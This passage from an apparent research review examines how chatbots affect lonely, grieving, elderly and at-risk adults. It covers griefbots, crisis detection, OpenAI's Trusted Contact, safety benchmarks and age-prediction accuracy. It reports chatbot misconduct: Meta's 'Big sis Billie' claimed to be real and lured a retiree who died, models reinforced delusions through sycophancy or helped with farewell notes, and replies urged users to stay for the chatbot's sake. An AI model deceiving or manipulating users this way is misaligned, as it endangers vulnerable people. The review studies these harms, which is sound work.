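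The effect is small. If the groups began equal, the typical person in the two-week group would end up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Expectations could explain some of it, since people knew they were giving up ChatGPT for two weeks and may have expected to feel closer to others. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group finishing compared with 74% of the one-day group, although an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results.

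The finding is important because the participants' use was so ordinary. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics were relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they went without it, they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If a chatbot makes people lonelier by replacing these requests, rules about romance or emotional language won't prevent that loneliness.

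### Keeping an isolated user in touch with people

Those rules could still reduce attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion and showed a personal interest in the user. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

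Warm versions of the chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future, but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. Over the month, people found the warm versions less appealing but grew more attached to them. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less than if they had all talked to a cold version. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, not far above that of the typical model released in 2025.

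This suggests that a chatbot for isolated people should be friendly without acting as though it needs or misses them. But an extremely cold chatbot can also upset people. Among those who chose to say goodbye at the end of the study, 16% of people with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of people with the other versions.

Fang and colleagues propose that a chatbot become more emotionally distant as a person's use rises, and encourage them to see other people. The encouragement looks safer than the distance, because in their trial the neutral voice was associated with the worst social outcomes among heavy users. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a family recipe and suggest calling the sister who used to cook it. No one tested such prompts in these trials, but they fit the evidence better than a ban on companionship, which could take away a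 lonely person's comfort without giving them anyone to talk to.

### How people build griefbots

A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. A company might build one by training a model on the person's messages, emails, social media posts and perhaps voice recordings, or by having a model look up relevant passages in this material before each reply. The simplest method is to describe the person to an ordinary chatbot and ask it to play them. In each case the model produces new sentences in the person's style, so its replies can include things the person never said. A bot restricted to the collected material makes up less but soon repeats itself.

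Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month. One had written out a timeline of her relationship with her boyfriend, and another had supplied a friend's catchphrases. When a bot spoke out of character, users corrected it. One woman told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Twenty of the 26 had used a general-purpose assistant, such as Doubao or ChatGPT, so rules aimed at specialist griefbot companies would not cover most of these users.

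### What mourners report

Most of Li and Lan's interviewees found comfort in their griefbots. They could talk about the dead at any hour without wearing out their friends. One woman had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. After talking to her grandmother's griefbot, she felt forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real.

The chatbots' ability to make up details made these conversations possible, but it could also disturb people's memories. Another woman showed an old photo to a chatbot imitating her grandmother and received a detailed story about a windy day and a scarf. Afterwards, she couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the event or the chatbot had made it up. Several users also let a relative's unpleasant traits gradually disappear from the imitation, and one said she was slowly forgetting those traits herself.

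Many interviewees worried about becoming dependent on the bots. The bots' mistakes helped, because when a bot got a memory wrong, it reminded people that they were talking to software. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, so users may need deliberate reminders instead.

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 bereaved adults who tried two versions of a griefbot for about 20 minutes each. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them, like a family archivist. Participants found the first more immediate but feared relying on it too much. Many also talked to the archivist as if their relative were there, which could limit its value as a safeguard.

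Both studies provide limited evidence about harm. Li and Lan recruited people from online communities interested in digital mourning and excluded anyone who had given up within a month, while Manning and colleagues saw each participant once. Neither study measured whether grief eased or persisted.

Many psychologists consider a continuing bond with the dead a normal part of mourning, and people have long talked to photographs and graves. But Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, argues that mourners have to accept the end of the physical relationship before they can reshape the bond. She fears that someone who talks to a griefbot every night will start to treat it as the dead person. Long experience with photographs offers little reassurance about this, because a photograph can't answer.

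### The woman who looked for her brother

Pierre and colleagues described psychosis in a 26-year-old woman whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a long period on call with little sleep, she asked ordinary ChatGPT, not a griefbot, whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function, but neither that knowledge nor the warning was enough to protect her.

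ChatGPT did little to encourage her second episode, which followed another period of poor sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate. Still, a safeguard for bereaved people would need to cover general assistants as well as griefbots, and to recognize a possible sign of illness when someone who isn't sleeping searches for messages from the dead.

### Consent, time limits and retirement

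The Cambridge ethicists Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska proposed in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024) that a griefbot should require the consent of both the person it imitates and the people who will talk to it. They also wanted companies to limit griefbots to adult users and to offer a dignified way to retire a bot, perhaps with a digital funeral.

Requiring consent protects the dead from being imitated by a chatbot when they would have objected, and it protects relatives from a chatbot that a dying parent ordered without asking them. It does not prevent dependence, because a mourner can become just as attached to a chatbot that everyone agreed to.

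A time limit addresses dependence more directly but is hard to set. Three of Manning and colleagues' participants chose someone who had died at least 20 years before, so a limit counted from the death makes little sense. Li and Lan's interviewees had used their bots for between one month and two years. Agreeing at the start on a date when the user will decide whether to continue would accommodate these differences better than a fixed cut-off. The designer could also stop the bot from learning about the mourner's new life. One man who sent recent photos of their village to a bot simulating his grandfather felt as though his grandfather were still alive.

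Companies need to plan how they will retire griefbots, because these services can shut down without a plan. HereAfter AI, which let families ask questions and hear answers in a dead relative's recorded voice, went offline in August 2026. A farewell conversation and a saved transcript would cost a company little. People seem to want such endings even with a chatbot that doesn't imitate anyone. In Kirk and colleagues' study of such a chatbot, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

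### Thongbue Wongbandue

The best-known death of an older chatbot user is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes how he died on his way to meet the chatbot. Facebook had become his main social outlet after his stroke in 2017, according to Longreads. He had recently got lost while walking in his own neighbourhood.

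The chatbot was "Big sis Billie", a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. During romantic chats on Facebook Messenger, it repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address, as Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) recounts. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark and died after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*

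Horwitz found that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real people. After Reuters asked about the guidelines, Meta changed its rules on chats with children. Wongbandue's impairment made the invitation especially dangerous for him, but no user benefits from a chatbot that lies about being human. Banning chatbots from claiming to be human or inviting people to meet would be a safeguard for all users.

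### When ordinary advice becomes dangerous

Most risks to older users are less dramatic and harder to cover with a single rule. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 incidents, 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum on elder care and six earlier studies to define 50 types of risk in five areas: mental well-being, money, medicine, privacy, and "toxicity", which includes manipulation and ageist bias. The risks range from unsafe advice on medication to undue influence over a will.

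Their main example is a user asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A younger adult might manage the job, but an older person with limited mobility could have a serious fall.

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,404 labelled prompts and replies, half safe and half unsafe. They gave ten models the same 500 risky prompts, each stating or implying that the user was old. They counted a reply as safe only if it acknowledged the age-related risk and avoided enabling the harm, for instance by suggesting that the user wait for help.

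| Model | Safe | Failed one requirement | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.2% | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 also did well, giving safe replies to 87.4% of the prompts. Qwen3-Max, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick gave safe replies to between 28% and 44%. Newer models have since overtaken all ten.

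Under this strict standard, a model fails if it tells an older user to wait for daylight and a helper but doesn't mention age. Most failures were partial in this way, and some people would prefer the reply that failed. The scores in the table cover only risky prompts, so they don't show how often a model would needlessly lecture a healthy 70-year-old.

Models often replied unsafely to prompts they could identify as unsafe. When Fan and colleagues asked models directly whether each prompt was unsafe, most flagged at least 60% of the prompts, and one flagged about 95%. Adding a program that first analysed the risk and passed its analysis to the chatbot raised DeepSeek's share of safe replies from 39.6% to 91.8%. Existing safety filters helped little. Llama Guard 3 caught only about a third of the risky prompts, which rarely contain anything openly harmful, until the researchers trained it on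 their own examples.

Age is a crude guide to these dangers. A 40-year-old with poor balance shouldn't repair the light alone either, while a 70-year-old retired electrician may be capable of it. A chatbot could instead ask whether the user is steady on a ladder and whether anyone else is at home. This vulnerability-based safeguard would work without an identity check.

Fan and colleagues also adapted a filter so that caregivers can write their own safety rules. This could suit a family looking after someone with dementia, provided that the person agrees while they still can. Relatives sometimes exploit older people, so a service shouldn't give a relative control merely because they ask.

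### Companions for older people

Older people can also benefit from artificial company. The best evidence comes from trials of Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch and voice but doesn't talk. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility to sessions with Paro or to their usual activities. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the control group.

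Moyle and colleagues ran a larger trial of Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in Australia (*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, 2017). Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it outperformed a plush toy only at getting people to engage with it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something to hold and a visitor who brings it.

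Paro's good record doesn't show that talking companions are safe, because a robotic seal can't give medical advice or propose a meeting. Fang and colleagues found that older participants were somewhat more likely to end their trial emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, although the average age of participants was only 40. Julian De Freitas, whose study found the short-term relief from loneliness, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that companions for the elderly would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

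### Would a teen mode protect these adults?

OpenAI's teen mode places limits on romance and emotional dependence and includes notices that ChatGPT is an AI. Applying those safeguards to adults would affect some of these risks far more than others.

| Risk to an adult | Likely effect of a teen mode |
|---|---|
| Romance with a chatbot | Large reduction |
| Mistaking a chatbot for a person | Considerable reduction |
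| Attachment without romance | Some reduction, if the model follows the rules |
| Asking AI instead of friends or family | Little or none |
| Dependence on an imitation of a dead relative | Partial, and mainly for dead partners |
| Confusing invented memories with real ones | Little or none |
| Unsafe advice on repairs, medicines or money | Little or none |

The entry on attachment is uncertain because ChatGPT's friendly manner hardly changed in teen mode when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested it. Even a colder model would probably leave users about as lonely as before, because the colder versions in Kirk and colleagues' study reduced attachment without improving social health.

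A rule against chatbots that express romantic love would affect mourners arbitrarily. One woman could lose a chatbot that imitates her dead boyfriend, while another could keep one that imitates her grandmother and invents memories.

Rules like OpenAI's might have saved Wongbandue, since they would have barred the chatbot from romancing him and claiming to be real. Applying Meta's own rules for minors to him might not have helped, because Meta's internal policies at the time permitted romantic and sensual chats with minors, according to *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

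A teen mode can also alert a parent, but it gives no similar role to a wife or an adult daughter. Wongbandue's family tried to keep him at home that evening and learned only later that the friend he was going to meet was a chatbot.

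## How can a chatbot service recognise an adult at risk, and what can it do then?

A chatbot service can scan conversations for signs of danger and respond in ways that range from using a gentler tone to contacting the police. Companies have aimed most of these systems at suicide, self-harm and violence, so an adult with delusions or dementia who mentions none of these will often get no more than a careful reply. Current models usually recognise a suicidal user but often leave out a step that clinicians would want. Companies have published many test scores, but these don't show whether fewer people come to harm.

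### From a message to a response

Detection often starts with a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories. It scans a conversation as it happens and scores it for risks such as suicidal intent. If the score passes a threshold the company chose, the service responds.

A low threshold for flagging users catches more people in danger, but it also flags more novelists and worried friends. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content because its classifiers underestimated how serious it was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Anthropic prefers to flag too many users rather than too few. According to its published protocol, its classifier looks for suicidal thoughts, but also for fiction about suicide and for users who want to help somebody else. Flagging this broadly does little harm because a flag only produces a banner that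 the user can dismiss. It would do much more if every flag led to a phone call to the user's spouse.

Companies also train the chatbot itself to notice distress and adjust its replies, which makes it a second detector. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the helpline banner in Claude comes from a separate classifier. This separation should help in long conversations, because the classifier, unlike the chatbot, has no earlier replies to stay consistent with.

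Recognising risk also depends on how much text the system considers. A question about writing a will is ordinary on its own but worrying an hour after the user has said he wants to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes meant to catch such cases. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take more account of earlier parts of a conversation and introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry a serious concern from one conversation into later ones for a limited time.

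In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. That could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so the figure shows little about how many responses are still unsafe. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes.

These changes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They would not cover a man whose belief in a secret mission grows over ten conversations unless he also talked about hurting himself or someone else.

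### Responses in order of intrusion

| Response | Who else learns of the risk | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Change of tone | Nobody | An oddly careful reply |
| Crisis information | Nobody | A banner to dismiss |
| Suggested break | Nobody | An interruption |
| Switch to a safer model | Nobody | The model they had chosen |
| Human review | Company staff | A stranger reads a private conversation |
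| Notice to a contact | A friend or relative | Embarrassment, perhaps a strained relationship |
| Referral to emergency services | Police or medical staff | Officers at the door |

OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT's tone to change. A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, tells him that nothing outside him can steal or insert thoughts, and takes him through a calming exercise. It suggests talking to a doctor or a friend and gives a crisis line. This is far better than agreeing with him, but the reply ends by inviting him to keep talking to ChatGPT, and a person in that state may need to stop chatting.

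Google and Anthropic display crisis information differently. When Gemini recognises a possible suicidal crisis, it shows a one-touch option to call, text or chat with a hotline, which stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). Claude shows a crisis banner that does not reappear for about two hours after a user has seen it. This is less disruptive for a novelist writing about suicide, but if someone's crisis deepens during those two hours, any further prompt to seek help has to come from Claude's own replies.

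Anthropic gets its helpline listings from ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of services in more than 170 countries. A referral helps only if somebody answers, and Anthropic warns users that they may have to wait. Google's charitable arm is giving crisis lines $30 million over three years to increase their capacity.

Google has trained Gemini not to confirm the false beliefs of people with delusions, and to distinguish gently between what they feel and what is true. Google does not mention alerting anyone else in such cases.

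A service can suggest a break when it detects signs of distress rather than after a set time. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to safer models, which may upset a user who is attached to a particular model.

Human review is a much bigger step. In August 2025, OpenAI said a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A ban would stop the chatbot from encouraging a paranoid user but would not warn the person he was planning to attack.

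At that time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Not involving the police may also be safer, since a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone who believes that people are after him. But when someone is alone and in immediate danger, the police may be the only people who can arrive in time.

Anthropic does not send conversations to helplines, but it has an internal procedure for concerns that reach it from outside, such as a report from another person. Its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The public protocol does not specify what they may do next.

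### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Adults can choose one person they know for OpenAI to alert in a mental health crisis. OpenAI launched this option in May 2026. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, it builds on youth protections that OpenAI introduced about eight months earlier.

If a 45-year-old woman names her sister as her trusted contact in ChatGPT, the sister receives an invitation and has a week to accept it (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The sister doesn't need a ChatGPT account. If she declines or forgets, the feature stays off and the woman has to choose someone else.

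If OpenAI's automated systems later detect that the woman may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister. It encourages her to contact her sister first and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends her sister a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

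The message tells the sister that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks her to check in. It contains no quotations or transcript. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, human review takes place only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify her contact.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the sister to ask plainly whether the woman is thinking of ending her life, to offer to call a helpline together, and to contact emergency services if the danger is immediate. It also tells her that she isn't responsible for keeping the woman safe.

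The human review should filter out most novelists before anyone contacts their relatives. Leaving out the transcript protects the woman's privacy, but without it her sister can't tell whether the danger is minutes or weeks away. The one-hour target covers only the review, and the only contact might be asleep or on a plane. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service and warns users not to rely on it alone.

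The warning to the user is probably the best part of the design, because it may prompt the woman to ring her sister herself. But it also gives someone who wants to hide a plan the chance to stop typing or open another chatbot. Users can remove their contact at any time, presumably even in the minutes after a warning.

### Whom an opt-in contact misses

Many people who would want a trusted contact may not know they can have one. When a reporter and producer tested ChatGPT's trusted contact feature for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user at sign-up. The voice version, which didn't support the feature, at first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" prompt a distressed user to set it up during typed conversations, and that adoption had been good, but gave no figures. Work and school accounts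 don't have the feature.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that services should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

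Better publicity won't help someone who has nobody to name. A very isolated person could ask a support worker to take the role, but those most in need may not have one. The service can offer them little beyond a helpline.

Others have people around them and don't want those people to know. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to see themselves as a burden. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide, confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Had the feature existed then, she could have named any of them, but she might not have, given how carefully she kept her thoughts from them all.

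People who don't think they are ill have no reason to sign up for Trusted Contact, and it would do little for them if they did. At launch, OpenAI said talk of self-harm would trigger the feature, and its later help page mentions only suicide. Someone who believes he has bent time, or who is packing to meet a chatbot in New York, wouldn't trigger it.

Extending the trigger to delusions would create a different problem. Stein-Erik Soelberg might well have named his mother, whom he later killed, as the person to alert. An alert might have warned her, but if he had learned of it, he could have taken it as proof that she was part of a plot against him.

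### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Detecting risk is only useful if the chatbot then responds well. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested the replies of 25 chatbots using 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, involving both adults and minors. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, they also listed what a good reply should do and weighted each item by importance, usually by rewriting a language model's draft. Three language models then judged whether the replies met each item.

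| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The models were good at avoiding harmful replies and much worse at calming the user down. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help. Most of these conversations still ended with a reply that offered some route to another person, but 18% did not, which is about 6% of the crises that models fully recognised.

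Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that scores from a strict checklist match a clinician's overall opinion. Nearly all the conversations had one or three messages from the user, so they don't show how models behave after hours of chatting. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers deliberately tried to make one small Gemini model fail. It failed in 18, most often through sycophancy.

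Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a larger study with more than 50,000 simulated conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave it anonymised patterns from a week of real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the leading models were less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions outright, but most would still help with a farewell note when the user was clearly in distress. Many replies expressed concern for the user but still included worrying material, so a test that only checks for a hotline number would pass some dangerous answers.

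### Better scores and fewer people harmed

A model's score depends heavily on how the company tests it, and a company that publishes only single-message results can make its model look almost perfect. In late 2025, Anthropic ran three tests of how its models handled suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, in 86% of longer scenarios, and in 91% of tests where it took over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7%, 78% and 73% on the same tests.

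OpenAI reported that GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's rules rose after the October 2025 update, from 27% to 92% in difficult mental health conversations and from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so even a perfect score would partly depend on whose judgement OpenAI had adopted.

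OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real conversations had fallen by 65% in both areas. This is stronger evidence because it concerns replies that users actually received, but it still measures only ChatGPT's text. Biometric Update's *Calls for chatbot age assurance increase as allegations of self-harm, psychosis grow* reports an objection from the psychologist Scott Wallace that such gains are measured against OpenAI's own categories and tests and don't show that fewer people are being harmed.

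Outside testers can address part of his objection. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers described self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. But the testers posed as teenagers, and they too could judge only the replies.

For a good reply to save a life, the user has to read it, contact someone, reach them and get useful help. Anthropic cites studies in which crisis counselling reduced distress, but these are evidence for the counselling, not for a banner that advertises it. Companies could count how many people open a helpline from a banner, how many notices go to trusted contacts and how often the contact reaches the user. These figures wouldn't prove that a safeguard prevents deaths, but a very low number at any stage would show where it fails.

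### Checking the chatbot instead of the user

A service can also look for danger in what its chatbot writes. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming a human life history
- claiming a body
- claiming emotions
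- asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human company
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user invade someone's privacy

The team used software to write prompts that might provoke each behaviour and collected 47,062 replies, mostly from Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini models. A language model checked nearly every reply for all eight behaviours, three times each, and the majority verdict became the label. One person then labelled a sample of 644 replies and agreed with the model 92.4% of the time.

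The best detector works in two stages. A simple statistical model screens each reply, and anything suspicious goes to a large language model for a second opinion. A reply counts as a detection only if both agree. On replies that the human had labelled and the team had held back for testing, the detector's precision (another name for positive predictive value) was 0.86. Its recall, the share of real cases that it found, was 0.76. A common way to combine the two is

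F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The average F1 over the eight behaviours was 0.79. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect, with an F1 below 0.6 for every method. Detection was also weak in role-play. In chats from the companion app Replika, the language model working alone flagged more than a quarter of replies as claims to have a body, and most of those replies contained stage directions, such as descriptions of a character's actions.

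Screening first reduces computation enough to run the method on a large service. In a sample of 10,066 replies from ordinary chats with older ChatGPT models, it cut calls to the large model by 97%. The detector flagged 1.5% of those replies, compared with 14.9% of replies in DelusionEval, the collection of chats with people who had experienced delusions.

In the DelusionEval chats, the behaviours also tended to occur in consecutive replies. After the chatbot had asked a user to stay for the chatbot's sake, its next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to make the same appeal. Some of this must reflect differences between conversations, since a chatbot playing a devoted lover will make such appeals throughout. Even so, several such replies in a row are more worrying than a single one.

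Akpinar and colleagues nevertheless warn against using detections to judge a particular user or conversation. An affectionate sentence may be harmless to one person and bad for another, and a detector that analyses only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. They also chose the eight behaviours partly because they were easy to measure, and they haven't yet linked any pattern of detections to what later happened to users. If 1.5% of ordinary replies are flagged, someone who receives 100 of them will have one or two flagged on average, so a service that treated a flag as a sign of illness would soon classify most regular users as ill.

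The method is better suited to supervising the chatbot. If a new model claims to have feelings twice as often as the old one, engineers can correct it for all users without deciding which ones are vulnerable. But the method would not find a suicidal person whose chatbot is behaving well, and the list has no category for agreeing with a specific delusion, such as that the neighbours are spying.

### Settings and limits that users choose while well

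Users can set up some protections themselves, so these don't depend on a detector. Anthropic's banner can link to a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. In about five minutes, a person writes down their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic recommends that people make the plan when they feel steadier, so that it is ready when they feel worse. Koko doesn't ask for an account or see any Claude conversations.

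A service could apply the same idea to the chatbot. Someone who has had a manic episode might ask it to close at midnight, forget earlier conversations and never play a romantic partner. ChatGPT already has quiet hours and a memory switch for teenagers whose parents link their accounts, so an adult version would mostly mean letting users set these limits for themselves, without having to reveal a diagnosis.

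The weakness is that a person who is manic at 2 a.m. will turn the limit off. Gambling companies deal with a similar problem through self-exclusion, in which gamblers ban themselves for a fixed period and can't lift the ban early. A chatbot could make stricter settings take effect at once and looser ones only after several days. This delay might work less well than self-exclusion does for gambling, because a user can open a rival chatbot within a minute.

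Self-chosen limits would suit people who have been ill before and know their own warning signs. For example, the woman who looked for her dead brother through ChatGPT could have set a limit after her first stay in hospital. But most of the affected patients at Vanderbilt had no earlier episode to learn from.

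## How often does each approach flag the wrong people?

ChatGPT's age prediction probably puts more minors than adults in teen mode, while a system that looked for signs of psychosis could easily be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Base rates explain much of the difference. Roughly one ChatGPT user in nine is under 18, but fewer than one in a thousand shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The error rates are mostly unknown, and OpenAI has published none for its age prediction. How much the errors matter depends on what the service does next, since showing someone a helpline banner by mistake does far less harm than calling their mother by mistake.

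### What is known about ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI's system at times misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. This is the main public figure, and it comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder also reports about 100 million users under 18 a week, so a 12% error rate would place about 12 million of them in the adult version. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same percentage but also relies on the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation.

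The rate may have changed since then, and it isn't clear which minors OpenAI counted. A 15-year-old who gives her real date of birth goes into teen mode without any prediction, so if the 12% covers all minors, the system must miss a much larger share of those who lie. For example, if 70 million of the 100 million gave their real age, 12 million misses would be 40% of the other 30 million. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, the system never reacted to supposed 13-year-olds on adult accounts. That would fit a high miss rate among minors who lie, though the test involved only a few accounts for a week.

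OpenAI has not said how often its age prediction mistakes adults for teenagers. Its help page says the system "is not perfect", and its January 2026 announcement promised to improve accuracy without saying how accurate the system was. Some adults have ended up in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes their complaints and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics could mislead the system.

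Complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate. If the system misjudged only one adult in 1,000, that would still be about 800,000 people, enough to produce many complaints. Counting successful appeals would underestimate the rate because some adults refuse to appeal. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie. Others may use ChatGPT only for recipes and never notice the change.

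### An illustration with 900 million users

Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million minors and 800 million adults among its weekly users, and age prediction misclassifies 12% of the minors as adults and 5% of the adults as minors. The 5% is an assumption for illustration.

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as under 18 | 88 million | 40 million | 128 million |
| Not flagged | 12 million | 760 million | 772 million |

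The positive predictive value is 88 ÷ 128, or 69%, so almost a third of the people flagged would be adults. The general formula is

positive predictive value = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate, d is the share of minors the system detects and f is the share of adults it wrongly flags.

The result depends heavily on f. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of adults, 92% of the users it put in teen mode would be minors. If it wrongly flagged 11%, only half would be.

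OpenAI chooses teen mode in doubtful cases, which raises f in order to raise d. If a more cautious setting halved missed minors to 6 million but doubled misjudged adults to 80 million, OpenAI would restrict about seven more adults for each extra minor it caught.

### Estimating age from a face

Much better data exist for age estimation from photographs, which companies use mainly to settle disputes about a user's age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software on millions of images from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. An August 2025 update to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 algorithms.

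Even good age-estimation algorithms are typically wrong by two or three years for young adults, so a service usually sets its threshold above the legal age. Under a policy called Challenge 25, anyone the software estimates to be under 25 must prove their age another way. NIST treats the software as a detector of adults, so it uses "false positive" to mean a minor who passes.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults aged 18 to 71 sent to a second check | 20-year-olds sent to a second check |
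|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second version) | 1.9% | 14.0% | 90% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 12.6% | 88% |
| Yoti (third version) | 6.7% | 9.2% | 76% |
| Viante.AI | 37.3% | 3.6% | 31% |

These figures come from photographs taken in immigration offices. The weakest algorithm let 52% of 17-year-olds pass. The algorithms that caught nearly all of them did so by sending more adults to a second check, mostly people in their early twenties. The average for adults gives every year of age equal weight, so a chatbot popular with students would send a larger share of its adult users to a second check than the average.

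Accuracy also varies with sex and place of birth. The third version of Yoti's algorithm classified 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia as 25 or over, compared with 2% of boys from the same region. Hanaoka and colleagues found that most algorithms made this error more often with girls, although some made it more often with boys in certain groups.

The software is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best Challenge 25 result in May 2026 was an error rate of 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. The software may also be more accurate on a modern phone than on NIST's small, uneven photographs. According to Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, the average error for 13- to 17-year-olds is 2.67 years on NIST's images but 1.1 years in Yoti's own tests on larger ones. Independent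 tests in Australia were closer to Yoti's results.

### Judging age from a conversation

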